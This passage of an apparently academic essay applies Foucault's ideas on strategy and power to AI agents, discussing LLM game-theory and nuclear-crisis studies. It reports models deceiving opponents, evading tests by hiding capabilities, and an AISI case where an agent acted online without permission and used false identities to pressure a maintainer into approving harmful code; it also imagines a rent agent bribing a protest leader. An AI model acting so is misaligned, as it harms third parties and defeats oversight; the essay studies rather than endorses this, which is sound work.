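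Brenner distinguished this from the work of older functionalists such as Bronislaw Malinowski and Talcott Parsons, who thought that every society had the same basic needs, such as keeping itself in equilibrium. Foucault thought that needs belonged to particular times and places and grew out of particular conflicts. Brenner even says that Foucault would have refused to explain an institution by its benefits to the social structure. Yet he also quotes Foucault as writing that "every system of power is presented with the same problem", that of ordering large numbers of people, which sounds a good deal like the older view.

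Brenner called Foucault's account of the prison's failure a textbook functionalist explanation. He placed it under what Elster called the Strong Functional Paradigm, the assumption that "all institutions or behavioral patterns have a function that explains their presence". A historian who assumes this and finds a practice with no obvious function will keep looking until they find one.

Foucault should have recognised the danger, because his complaint about historians who deduce everything from the rule of the bourgeoisie also applies to his account of the prison. Prisons turned thieves into worse thieves, and he explains this by saying that discipline needed delinquents. If prisons had turned thieves into honest workmen, one could have said that discipline needed obedient workers.

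Brenner's main interest was in resistance. Foucault said that there is resistance wherever there is power, but his histories describe power at great length and resistance hardly at all. Brenner thought this followed from treating power as a coordinated system of functions, because resistance can then only be whatever gets in the system's way. He compared this with Parsons's definition of deviance as behaviour that fails to fit a society's established norms. Either way, the analyst learns nothing about what resisters want, how they organise or why they sometimes win. In the chapter on delinquency, lawbreaking and the measures against it both serve the system, so resistance no longer even obstructs power and the two become impossible to tell apart.

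Part of this argument depends on Brenner's definition of a function, since Foucault never defined the term. Brenner counts any discourse, practice or effect that has an intended or hidden consequence in its social setting. Almost everything people do has some consequence, so by this definition almost any historian is a functionalist. Calling Foucault a functionalist therefore proves little without evidence that he uses the consequences to explain the practices. He does so for the prison, but much less for the mills or the courts.

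Brenner also mentions a case that counts against his argument. At public executions in France, the crowd sometimes mocked the authorities and treated the condemned man as a hero. This disorder increasingly threatened the sovereign whose power the execution was meant to display, and a different way of punishing replaced public execution. Resistance here did more than hinder the system, because it made one tactic too dangerous to continue and created an opening for another. The workers of Mulhouse did something similar by leaving, since their employers would otherwise have had little need to house them.

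Still, Brenner has a point that even these stories leave out what the crowd and the workers wanted. We learn only how the crowd's behaviour affected the king's power and how the workers' departures affected the mills. Brenner thought Foucault had begun to see the problem by 1982, when he described power as actions upon other actions and resistance as a strategy of struggle, using "strategy" in the ordinary sense of something people can have. Taking this seriously would have meant rewriting the histories to include more people.

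### People's tactics and nobody's strategy

One defence of Foucault applies the two terms of his formula, "intentional" and "nonsubjective", to different things. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (1996), in *Power, Subjectification, and Resistance in Foucault*, reads him as saying that individuals and groups intend their tactics, while strategies are the unintended but regular effects of many tactics combined. "Intentional" then describes what the mill owner does, and "nonsubjective" describes what the mill owners, philanthropists and deputies bring about together.

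This reading removes the will that belongs to nobody, and it agrees with what Foucault says about explicit tactics. It is probably the best version of the thesis, but it does not fit every line of the text. Foucault applies both adjectives to power relations, without giving one to tactics and the other to strategies, and he says that a strategy itself has aims which an observer can decipher. A literal reader will want to say that the strategy is intentional at its own level. But that raises Taylor's question again, because nobody has explained what it is for a strategy to have an aim that no person has. Heller's reading avoids the question only by treating the "aims" of a strategy as a manner of speaking, as when we say that a river looks for the sea.

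Foucault's remark that a relation of forces needs manoeuvres to last and spread supports Heller here, because it means that a strategy does not keep itself going. Employers change the rent, psychiatrists court the judges, and an arrangement would presumably collapse if everyone stopped working at it. But the remark doesn't explain why some manoeuvres succeed and others, such as those for the abandoned housing schemes, don't.

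### What could close the loop

At least three mechanisms could meet Elster's demand, or come close: imitation, selection and deliberate reuse. Foucault mentions or implies all three without separating them, though each needs different evidence.

Imitation is the simplest way for a practice's effects to help cause its spread. A mill owner hears that workers at Mulhouse stay longer when they live in company houses, so he builds some. The effect of the Mulhouse houses is then a cause of his. To show this, a historian would want letters, dates and records of visits, and evidence of whether owners copied what worked or what was in fashion. People often copy useless things, and in that case the spread of a practice is not evidence of its benefits.

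Selection doesn't require anyone to notice anything. In an invented example, half of a hundred mills house their workers. Each year 2 per cent of the mills with housing and 10 per cent of the others close, and no owner ever changes his policy. After twenty years, about 33 mills with housing and 6 without remain, so the share that house their workers has risen from half to about 85 per cent. To an observer, the owners would seem to have decided to settle their workforce, although none had decided anything new. Foucault reports nothing of the kind, but the mechanism could work for mills because there were many of them and they could fail. It is a poor candidate for explaining the French prison system, which had no domestic competitor and couldn't go bankrupt.

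In deliberate reuse, somebody notices that a practice has an effect it was not meant to have, and keeps the practice for that effect. The state took over the procedures by which families and doctors had confined the insane, and the police made use of delinquents. Foucault describes this kind of case most often, and it is the easiest to document, because people who reuse something tend to argue for it and ask for money. It does not satisfy Elster's fourth condition, so in his terms it is not a functional explanation, but it does explain how the benefit keeps the practice going. It also makes people's choices part of the explanation. If many people reuse things for their own reasons, there is still no strategist, but the claim that nobody is in charge becomes less convincing the more the reuse passes through a single office that compares effects across the whole country.

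The alliance between psychiatrists and magistrates comes closest, among Foucault's cases, to including its own feedback. The psychiatrist's opinion allowed the magistrate to pass sentence, which gave the magistrate a reason to call the psychiatrist again. Each call raised the standing of psychiatry and made the next call more natural. Both sides knew what they were getting, and neither needed to understand the whole arrangement. A historian could check court records to see whether judges who had once used an expert were more likely to use another.

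The Mulhouse case is more doubtful because Foucault gives no instance of one owner learning from another. Imitation is still very plausible there, and the philanthropic societies and employers' unions are the obvious ways it could have spread.

The thesis therefore explains something when a historian can show how the effects of the tactics helped to keep the tactics going. Calling them a strategy that nobody devised is then informative, because we know why the measures fitted together and why they lasted. Without such a mechanism, the word "strategy" only redescribes the fact that they fitted together. The 1976 passage, taken by itself, gives no such mechanism. Historians can usefully learn from it what to look for, but not whether they will find it.

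The local planners in these mechanisms need not be human. Taylor's demand mentions people because he took history to consist of human action, but one can extend it to anything that picks its steps in order to reach a goal. The AI agent with the rent letters already links an effect to its cause when it keeps the wording that brings in money. Other landlords or their agents can copy the wording, and landlords whose agents do badly may sell their properties to those whose agents do well. Selection requires the least of the planners, since in the example of the hundred mills it makes no difference whether an owner built his houses after long thought, on a whim or because a machine told him to.

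## Which AI systems make plans of their own, and in what sense

A machine that sends out letters by a fixed rule can be part of a strategy that nobody devised, but it could not devise one itself. Whether an AI agent could do so depends partly on whether it chooses its actions to achieve an aim or only writes text that reads as if it did.

### Three ordinary meanings of "strategy"

Foucault (1983) noted in *The Subject and Power* that people use the word "strategy" in three ways. It can refer to the means someone chooses to reach an end. It can also refer to the way a player in a game acts in view of what the others will probably do and what they probably expect from him. Finally, it can refer to the procedures one side in a confrontation uses to take away its opponent's means of fighting, until the opponent gives up.

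The rent agent's plan can count as a strategy in each of these senses. When the agent drops the letters that bring in no money, it chooses means to an end. It might also learn that tenants ignore a first reminder because they expect a second, and so write the first one as though it were the last. That would be a move based on what other people expect. If the tenants threatened to withhold their rent together, the agent might win the confrontation by offering their spokesman a private discount so that the protest collapsed.

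Such a plan would still not be a strategy in Foucault's 1976 sense, because it covers only one company's tenants. In the later essay, Foucault comes closer to that sense when he uses "power strategy" for all the means used to exercise power effectively or to maintain it. He again does not say who uses them.

Foucault says the three meanings come together in war and in games, where the object is to leave an adversary unable to continue. He calls this "a very special type of situation" and says that one must keep the meanings apart elsewhere. His warning applies to much of the evidence about AI, because most experiments on whether AI models plan are games. A game gives the model an opponent, a score and a point at which somebody has won. A model that plays well may still be poor at pursuing an aim when nobody has told it who its opponents are or what would count as success.

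### Tests for having a goal

In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, a way of predicting what a thing will do. One treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. People use this method when they expect a chess program to take an undefended queen, and they can do so without knowing its code. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and goals if its behavior can be reliably predicted this way, provided the stance adds predictive power. A lectern doesn't meet this condition, because people can predict that it will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to.

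The rent agent passes easily, since anyone who assumes it wants tenants to pay will predict most of its letters. But the stance works only for someone who already has a fair idea of what the thing wants. We have a fair idea of what people want because we have known many of them. A language model is harder to predict this way because it has learned from the writing of people with all sorts of wants and can imitate any of them. A prediction may succeed because it fits the character the instructions call for, and fail as soon as someone changes the instructions, so the stance doesn't settle whether the model has a goal underneath the character.

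*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, instead proposes a causal definition, in which an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not grow if someone fitted a wider pipe. If threatening letters began to send tenants to a lawyer while friendly ones brought in money, the rent agent would pass this test by switching to friendly letters. A program that mails the same demand on the fifth of every month would fail.

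This test is better here than Dennett's because it distinguishes aiming at a result from merely producing it. But it doesn't specify when the behaviour has to change. Almost any trained system would behave differently if engineers retrained it in the altered world, even one that works nothing out while in use. The hundred mills in the earlier example of selection raise the same difficulty. If housing workers had lost money, different mills would have survived, so the mills as a group would pass the test even though no owner ever changed his policy.

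Applied that generously, the definition might even make sense of the idea that a strategy has an aim which no person in it has. The aim would be the pattern's tendency to change when its effects change. This is a reconstruction that neither Foucault nor Kenton's group suggests, and Taylor would rightly want to see the tendency documented in each case. It also shows that anyone using the test must specify whether they are applying it to the agent alone or to the agent together with whatever trained or selected it.

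Matt MacDermott and colleagues put a number on goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). The idea is to guess a goal, use the guess to predict the agent's choices, and see how much better the predictions are than those of someone who gives every option an equal chance. For a single decision with n options, one can write the measure as

G = max over β of the average of [log₂ p(a | s) − log₂(1/n)]

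where s is the situation the agent faces and a is the option it takes. The average runs over what the agent actually does. The prediction p(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × U(s, a)), where U(s, a) is the value of the option according to the guessed goal. The number β allows for mistakes. When it is zero, the prediction treats all options alike, and when it is large, the prediction is that the agent will nearly always take the best one.

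Suppose the rent agent can send a friendly letter or a stern one. Half the tenants would pay only if sent the friendly letter, and half only if sent the stern one. The agent has some evidence of which kind each tenant is. The guessed goal is payment, so U is 1 for the right letter and 0 for the wrong one. If the agent picks the right letter 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β is about 1.39, which predicts that rate. The score is then 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28 bits. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would score 0, and one that was always right would score 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

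The measure can also tell some goals apart. The guess that the agent likes to send friendly letters would score 0, because it sends them half the time. The measure can't separate "get tenants to pay" from "produce a good payment report for the manager" until the two differ, as when the agent could falsify the report. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent finds the right letter. A program that looked up each tenant's letter in a table written by a clerk would score as well as one that worked out the letters itself.

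### Habits from training and plans made during a task

That table is a simple version of what training can produce. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over many examples until its outputs score better, and its behaviour can then look farsighted although the model considers no alternatives when it acts. Similarly, a chess player who has memorised an opening can play it well without considering other moves. Pricing programs can also learn by trial and error to keep prices high without working out a plan to do so.

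An agent plans during a task when it represents what might happen if it took different actions, uses that representation to choose, and revises its choice when something unexpected happens. There is no sharp line between this and behavior settled by training, because the ability to plan also comes from training, and experienced planners, human or machine, rely on habit wherever it is good enough. But the difference affects who could be a strategist. If training has already settled what a system does in every situation, the person who chose the training has made the choices that count, and the system is that person's instrument. An agent that forms its plan during the task makes choices that nobody made beforehand.

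The philosophical article *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) argues that newer agents can revise their goals as well as their plans. A rent agent, for example, might start with the goal of reducing late payments and change it to having fewer tenants who are likely to pay late. It could then decline to renew those tenants' leases, which nobody at the company had asked it to do. The article proposes a theory of how a system could maintain and adjust its purposes, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence that agents already do this.

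### Repeated games between models

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly test whether models take into account what others will do when they act. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but it may not over many rounds, because the other player can retaliate.

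The study consisted of seven tournaments, most of which started with 24 players: two copies each of ten well-known fixed rules, such as copying the opponent's last move, and two copies each of one Google model and one OpenAI model. Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every player played every other. Between phases, players with higher scores multiplied and weak ones died out. A match could end after any round, with a probability that differed between tournaments. The models saw the payoffs, the probability of the match ending and the moves so far, and were told to maximise their total score, explain their reasoning and then give a move. The models made almost 32,000 decisions.

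The chance that the game will end matters because it determines how much future rounds are worth. The table shows what each course of action would earn on average against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and never again, alongside what the more advanced pair of models did. These averages ignore the 30-round limit.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting | How often Google's model cooperated | How often OpenAI's model cooperated |
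|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Google's Gemini model stopped cooperating when cooperation was no longer advantageous, and its copies grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players. OpenAI's model cooperated even more and was extinct by the third phase. The tournaments are thus a rough version of the causal test. The experimenters changed what a move would lead to, and only Gemini adapted its behaviour to the change.

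The gap between the models is smaller than it looks, however. Each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted about 1.3 rounds on average. Around three quarters of all decisions were therefore opening moves, and OpenAI's model nearly always opened by cooperating. The two models' average points per move were also close, at 2.207 and 2.171. The population rule squares relative scores, which turns small advantages into large ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the core conditions only once, and the models were small even for 2025.

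Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two other language models classify a tenth of the written explanations by whether the player had considered how long the match might last and what sort of opponent it faced, and players often had. In the final tournament, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played one another, a statistical program and a random player. All three models cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that Gemini recognised opponents who could reciprocate. It might equally show that models which usually begin by cooperating seldom give one another a reason to stop.

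*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a larger study by Za, Panos and Čuhel, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven advanced models to examine how they expect others to behave. Some models seemed to treat a copy of themselves differently from other players. In controlled experiments, however, a stranger whose choices were correlated with the model's own drew as much cooperation as a correlated copy did, which showed that identity wasn't what mattered. This looks like reasoning of the form "whatever I choose, the other will probably choose too". It also suggests that agents could act together without an agreement if each expected the others to decide as it did.

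### Simulated nuclear crises

The prisoner's dilemma gives a player two options, so there is little to plan. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models a much richer problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

On every turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and itself, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an action and separately chose its actual action, without seeing the opponent's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software ranked them on a scale up to 1,000, but the models were given only verbal descriptions. Occasionally, the software simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and told only the player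 whose action it had changed.

Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low. Once a crisis had reached the nuclear level, Claude usually did more than it had announced. Payne reads this as a policy of building trust in order to exploit it later. If he is right, the early honesty served a later purpose, as one would expect from a plan that covers many turns. But a model that became more aggressive as a crisis grew, without intending to at the start, would leave the same record. To tell the two apart, one would need to find plans for the later betrayal in the model's private notes from the honest period.

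Deadlines strongly affected which model won. Without one, Claude won all six of its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. When the scenario set a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini had noted that it threatened more than it carried out. On the next turn GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne's main text gives this account, though some of his footnotes record all-out war as the model's own choice. Payne says that GPT-5.2 used its reputation as a weapon, but the model gave a more modest reason, that a "controlled but decisive" strike would force a halt before the deadline. GPT-5.2 may therefore have benefited from a reputation it never set out to build, a kind of success Foucault would have found familiar.

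The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Their mildest action was returning to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Threats worked badly. *Shall we play a game*, King's College London's short account of the same simulations, reports that opponents backed down only 25 per cent of the time after a model had used tactical nuclear weapons. A player pursuing the result it repeatedly claimed to want might have tried a concession at least once.

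### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then gives the tasks to AI agents and fits a curve to each agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%.

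METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

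An agent that finishes a task of several hours has kept to a goal through many steps and recovered from its own mistakes. This is hard to explain as a string of unconnected replies, and it is stronger evidence of sustained pursuit than a win in a game. It is weaker evidence of planning, because an agent can get a long way by repeatedly choosing a sensible next step. The time horizon is also measured on tasks that somebody else has defined, with results that a program can usually check. A strategist would have to decide for itself what success meant across institutions with different aims, and a longer time horizon is little evidence of whether an agent could do that.

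### Agents that plan for states

In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) considers what might happen if governments let AI systems guide their foreign policy. He uses "strategist" in the ordinary sense of someone who plans a country's moves against its rivals. He had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini work through scenarios, react to one another's moves and discuss what they had learned. He calls the evidence anecdotal because he used few scenarios and models.

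The exercises suggested to Mazarr that machines would make strategy continuously and quickly, trading dozens of moves a day and probing for advantages. Even models aware of the danger of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. He doubts that leaders would ever hand over their decisions completely. But he points to evidence that people who can pass tiring, uncertain thinking to an AI tend to give up their own judgement as well, and he worries that leaders would be afraid to step in once the exchange had become too fast to follow.

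Mazarr describes a great deal of planning, but the spiral into war need not be part of anyone's plan. Each model pursues an advantage for its own state, and the interaction of their plans produces a war that nobody wanted. So even if Mazarr is right about how capable these systems are, it doesn't follow that any of them is a strategist in the sense that Foucault's thesis excludes. That would require one of the models to have foreseen the spiral and steered it.

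### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models planned anything. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about deterrence and the prisoner's dilemma, and a good imitation of a strategist's memo will contain forecasts, suspicions and second thoughts. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that the models could not have memorised matches with uncertain endings against random players and other language models. They are right about the particular matches, but the standard textbook advice is to defect when there is probably no next round, and the instructions told the models exactly how likely a next round was.

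Imitation can still involve planning. People who apply a textbook rule to a new case are planning if they apply it because of what they expect to happen. The sceptic's case is stronger where the model's behaviour depends more on how the situation is worded than on what the consequences would be.

The crisis simulations give some reason to suspect this. Payne writes that the models produced their strategic assessments unprompted, but his procedure required an assessment and a forecast on every turn. It also had players record what they announced separately from what they did, which was a fairly strong hint that the two could differ. As an example of insight into an opponent, he quotes GPT-5.2's judgment that Gemini tended to make erratic gestures and took dangerous risks. But that judgment begins by citing the opponent's "leadership profile", and the materials describing each state included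 such profiles, so GPT-5.2 may have taken its judgment from the profile rather than from Gemini's moves.

The goals that experimenters hand out may matter even more. *When the world's at stake*, an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, reports a few runs of a similar exercise without specified goals, in which the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. It suggests that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. It acknowledges that the runs made two changes at once, in only three cases, and can't show which change mattered. Payne likewise could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of the story, because they came with particular scenarios. He also cites an earlier experiment on a US-China crisis, in which models were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario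 was framed.

The models' stated reasons did not always match what they did next. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a nuclear strike, but then forecast that it would only threaten again, and GPT-5.2 struck. Claude wrote that it might be underrating the risks of escalation and, on the same turn, escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Payne reasonably compares this with people who see a danger and fail to act on it. But we can't infer a model's plan from its notes, because they may be part of how it decides or may only accompany a decision it would have made anyway.

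Several experiments could help to separate the possibilities, and none of them requires new technology:

1. Keep the familiar wording and change the consequences. In the prisoner's dilemma, one could pay 2 points both to a player who defects against a cooperator and to the cooperator. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, even in a single round. A model that recites the textbook will go on defecting when the match is about to end.
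2. Keep the consequences and change the wording. Two shops that share a delivery van can face the same payoffs as two prisoners, and a planner should treat both cases alike.
3. Edit the notes. If someone replaces a forecast of restraint with a forecast of attack before the model chooses, and the choice stays the same, the forecast was doing no work.
4. Block a step halfway through a task. An agent with a plan should look for another route to the same end, and should also drop any preparations that were useful only for the old route.
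5. Vary the objective and the menu of moves separately, in all four combinations, and run each combination many times.

Blocking a step is probably the most telling of these tests, because a system acting from habit can behave the same way when the wording changes but will usually continue with preparations that no longer have a purpose. The answer may differ from one task to another. A model could plan when it repairs a program but recite what it has read when it plays a nuclear war game, a subject on which it has read a great deal and never faced the consequences.

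A system can have a plan in the sense that matters here without being conscious, because the tests concern what it does when its options, its information or the effects of its actions change. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* likewise treats the autonomy of agents as not implying consciousness or feeling. The rent agent has such a plan if it still aims to get tenants to pay after a court forbids its old method, and finds a new one.

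## Whether an AI agent can exercise power in Foucault's sense

An agent can plan well and still have no power over anybody. One that stacks boxes in an empty warehouse may plan further ahead than the agent with the rent letters, but nobody's behaviour depends on what it does. In *The Subject and Power* (1982), Foucault explained what makes an action an exercise of power, which he had not done in 1976. An AI agent can meet most of his conditions, partly because they are more demanding for the party subject to power than for the party exercising it.

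### Acting on what other people do

In the 1982 essay, Foucault describes power as actions upon other actions. These actions can tempt people, make things easier or harder for them, or at the extreme forbid something altogether. He calls this "government" in the sixteenth-century sense, which covered the direction of children, souls, families and the sick as well as states. Governing people in this sense means shaping the range of things they might do. The rent agent governs tenants in a small way when it offers a discount for paying early.

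Foucault distinguishes power from capacity, violence and communication. Capacity is the ability to change, use or destroy things. Violence acts directly on a body or a thing, and can only try to crush any resistance. Communication passes on information through language or other signs. All three usually occur together with power, but an example shows how they differ. Suppose a tenant falls behind with the rent. An AI agent that changes the electronic lock while the tenant is out is using a capacity, and a bailiff who carries the tenant into the street is using violence. Sending a letter that says the lock will change on Friday is communication, but it is also an exercise of power because it affects the choice of a tenant who can still pay, call a lawyer, move out or ignore it.

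Foucault says that power exists "only over free subjects", meaning people who have several possible ways of behaving. Slavery is not a power relation when the slave is in chains, because a chained person has no conduct left to influence. This freedom can be very small. In a 1984 interview, he said that even someone with "all power" over another person has it only as long as that person could still jump out of the window or kill the one who holds power.

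### Which party each condition binds

Foucault assumed people were on both sides, so he had little reason to say which side each condition applied to. The table is a reconstruction from the 1982 essay and the 1984 interview.

| Condition | Party exercising power | Party subject to power |
|---|---|---|
| One party acts on the other's actions, not on a body or thing | Must act in this way | Must be capable of acting |
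| The other party counts throughout as someone who acts | Must treat the other party so | Must be such a party |
| Several responses remain open | No requirement | Must have them |
| There is an objective | Must pursue one | No requirement |
| There is freedom | Required in 1984, unclear in 1982 | Required |

The entry on freedom is the hardest to settle. Foucault writes in 1982 that "freedom must exist for power to be exerted", and Patton takes this to mean that the party exerting power must be free to act. Foucault doesn't specify there whose freedom he means, and the surrounding sentences are about those subject to power. In 1984 he said outright that there must be some liberty "on both sides", but he explained only why the weaker side needs it.

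If the stronger side also needs freedom, the next question is how much. Patton thinks that for Foucault, a subject who acts need only be able to respond to a situation in one way rather than another. It need not know itself or make moral judgements. An AI agent that passes the tests for having a goal comes close to this. Patton also says that the forces on the two sides can differ in kind, since political and economic forces discipline human bodies.

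One sentence in the essay seems to exclude machines. Foucault says that we can speak of mechanisms of power only if we suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others". He was warning against treating power as a substance that works by itself, and he wasn't considering machines, so "persons" is better read as an assumption than as a condition he argued for. A stricter reader could reply that Foucault gives his topic as the history of how human beings become subjects, but this concerns the people over whom power is exercised and leaves open what might exercise it.

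### Taylor on liberation

Taylor rejected the idea that power depends on freedom. As Patton presents his argument, Taylor makes no distinction between power and domination. Exercising power means imposing something on people who already have their own desires and purposes, in a way that frustrates a desire that matters. Preventing someone from visiting their family would count, but preventing them from buying their favourite soap powder would not. Any constraint that one party can impose could also be absent, and removing it is liberation. Taylor concluded that Foucault could not use the concept of power while dismissing the idea of liberation from it.

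Patton replied in 1989 that Taylor and Foucault had different kinds of freedom in mind. Taylor meant freedom from interference by others, while Foucault meant the ability to act, which people must keep if anyone is to have power over them. A teacher has power over pupils because they are able to do their homework or not do it, and they have this ability even while the teacher is in the room. Patton accepts that power often reduces freedom in Taylor's sense, but he denies that this defines power.

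Taylor also argued that Foucault's own history of sexuality promised liberation. If power produced the belief that everyone has a natural sexuality waiting to be expressed, people could free themselves by seeing that the belief was false. Patton asked who or what would be set free. On Foucault's account, people have no finished self underneath, so those who give up the belief become a different kind of person.

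Patton successfully defends the coherence of Foucault's concept, but Taylor's point still holds for domination. Patton defines domination as a stable, unequal arrangement that can no longer be reversed, and making it reversible again would be liberation in any ordinary sense. On Patton's account, power is also so common that calling something power is no longer a criticism. This makes the claim that an AI agent exercises power easier to accept and less alarming.

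### Lazar and Ayala on opposite ends of the relation

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) holds that "all power is ultimately exercised by agents", and that AI systems can be such agents. He says A has power over B if A can get B to do what B otherwise wouldn't. A can do this by affecting B's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. Laws and customs often determine who has power over whom, but Lazar prefers to describe their other effects with concepts other than power.

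Lazar argues that, roughly, a system itself has power over someone when it can substantially affect that person, could do otherwise, and is not under any other agent's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules is usually a tool of the people who installed it. But a system may itself have power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast or on too large a scale for anyone to control. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases, and he does not require them to be conscious or morally responsible.

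Lazar's claim about agents is compatible with Foucault's claim about strategies, because a strategy that nobody devised still consists of tactics that somebody carries out. Lazar and Foucault differ more over control. Most people in Foucault's histories exercise power under someone else's orders, and a foreman who always obeys the mill owner still has power over the workers. Lazar's condition about control is useful for deciding whom to hold responsible, but Foucault's definition doesn't require it. The rent agent could exercise power in Foucault's sense even where Lazar would say that only the company had power.

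Kettner (2025), in *Eight Notes on Power and Algorithms*, draws a similar line between tools and agents. He takes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, the chance of getting one's way in a social relationship even against resistance, and adds that power requires control. Someone who turns on a light in a room full of gas may cause an explosion without having had the power to blow up the room. For Kettner, programs that only do the work people set them are "means of power" and have none themselves, but machines that learn can acquire some. Learning seems the wrong criterion, though, because a system can learn a rule once and then apply it mechanically, while a program written entirely by hand might choose each step for its effect on people.

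In *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, the philosopher Jesús Ayala (2026) mainly asks whether people have power over AI, and leaves AI's power over people to later work. Foucault distinguished power over people from capacity over things. Ayala finds it strange that Foucault took this distinction for granted, since he taught his readers to ask what a classification does to those it leaves out. Ayala compares the distinction to speciesism, in which people use a real difference between humans and animals to justify a hierarchy. He argues that leaving non-humans out of power relations is itself an operation of power.

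A classification can serve someone's purposes and still be correct, so Ayala's argument doesn't show that machines belong in power relations. Ayala also needs to specify whom the exclusion of machines has power over. If it is the machines, the argument assumes its conclusion. The argument could be reconstructed more convincingly as the claim that the exclusion gives companies power over people. For example, a landlord who insists that the rent agent is only a tool can tell tenants that there is nobody to argue with.

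Ayala also tries to show that generative AI resists its users. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one piece at random. The standard formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of piece i and T is a setting called temperature. If two pieces score 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73 per cent of the time when T is 1, 88 per cent when T is 0.5 and 62 per cent when T is 2. Some variation is therefore part of how these systems normally work, and a model may return something relevant that its user didn't ask for. Ayala calls this "oblique generativity". When users insist on getting exactly what they asked for, it forces them to rewrite the request or programmers to change the settings. He counts this as resistance, and says that resistance needs no intention as long as it makes the dominant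 party readjust.

Defining resistance as anything that makes the user readjust is too broad, since a warped door also makes its owner readjust. Ayala points out that a model's deviations, unlike the roll of a die, remain relevant to the request. But this doesn't make them opposition, because the random draw doesn't depend on what the user is trying to impose. Tenants on a rent strike start paying again when the landlord gives in, whereas a model at a fixed temperature keeps varying its output whether or not the user objects.

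Lazar holds that when an AI system is tightly controlled, its controllers have the power and the system is their instrument. Ayala instead sees the tight control as a power relation in which power is exercised over the system. Both could be partly right about a single agent. Ayala mentions the prison guard, who has been shaped by discipline and also watches over others. An AI agent might likewise be subject to a company while exercising power over the company's tenants.

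### Training: power or only capacity

Training is a good test of Ayala's view because it gives people more control over AI systems than they have ever had over one another. Engineers change a model's internal numbers directly instead of influencing its choices. On Foucault's account, this is an exercise of capacity rather than power, as tuning an engine would be.

Ayala could reply that discipline also forms the people it governs. Drill changes what a recruit's body can do, and Foucault still treats it as power. But during drill a recruit can still dawdle, pretend to be ill or desert. Changing a model's weights removes a tendency to refuse without overcoming a refusal. Even if a model were a subject in Foucault's sense, such complete control would leave no power relation. Foucault said in 1984 that no power relation exists when one party is wholly at the other's disposal and has become "his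 thing".

Real training is less complete than this. Ayala cites findings that some models behave differently when they detect a test and hide what they can do in order to avoid restrictions. If a model changes its behaviour because it expects engineers to retrain it, the prospect of retraining affects its actions, much as the prospect of an inspection affects how a factory is run. Ayala is cautious about this evidence, and his main argument doesn't depend on it. Still, the evidence suggests that ordinary training is capacity, while the threat of training could come closer to power over a model that planned around it. Instructing a working agent is a similar borderline case, because the agent can follow the instructions in various ways or fail to follow them.

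### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several AI models cybersecurity challenges. AISI reported in August that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted on the live internet without permission, against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its safeguards against cyber misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. According to Scientific American, it researched the project's maintainers and used false identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

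This is close to a textbook case of action on another's action. The agent needed a decision that only a maintainer could make, so it tried to influence it. If it had broken into the project and changed the code itself, it would have used a capacity instead. The maintainer could respond in several ways and chose one other than the one the agent was seeking.

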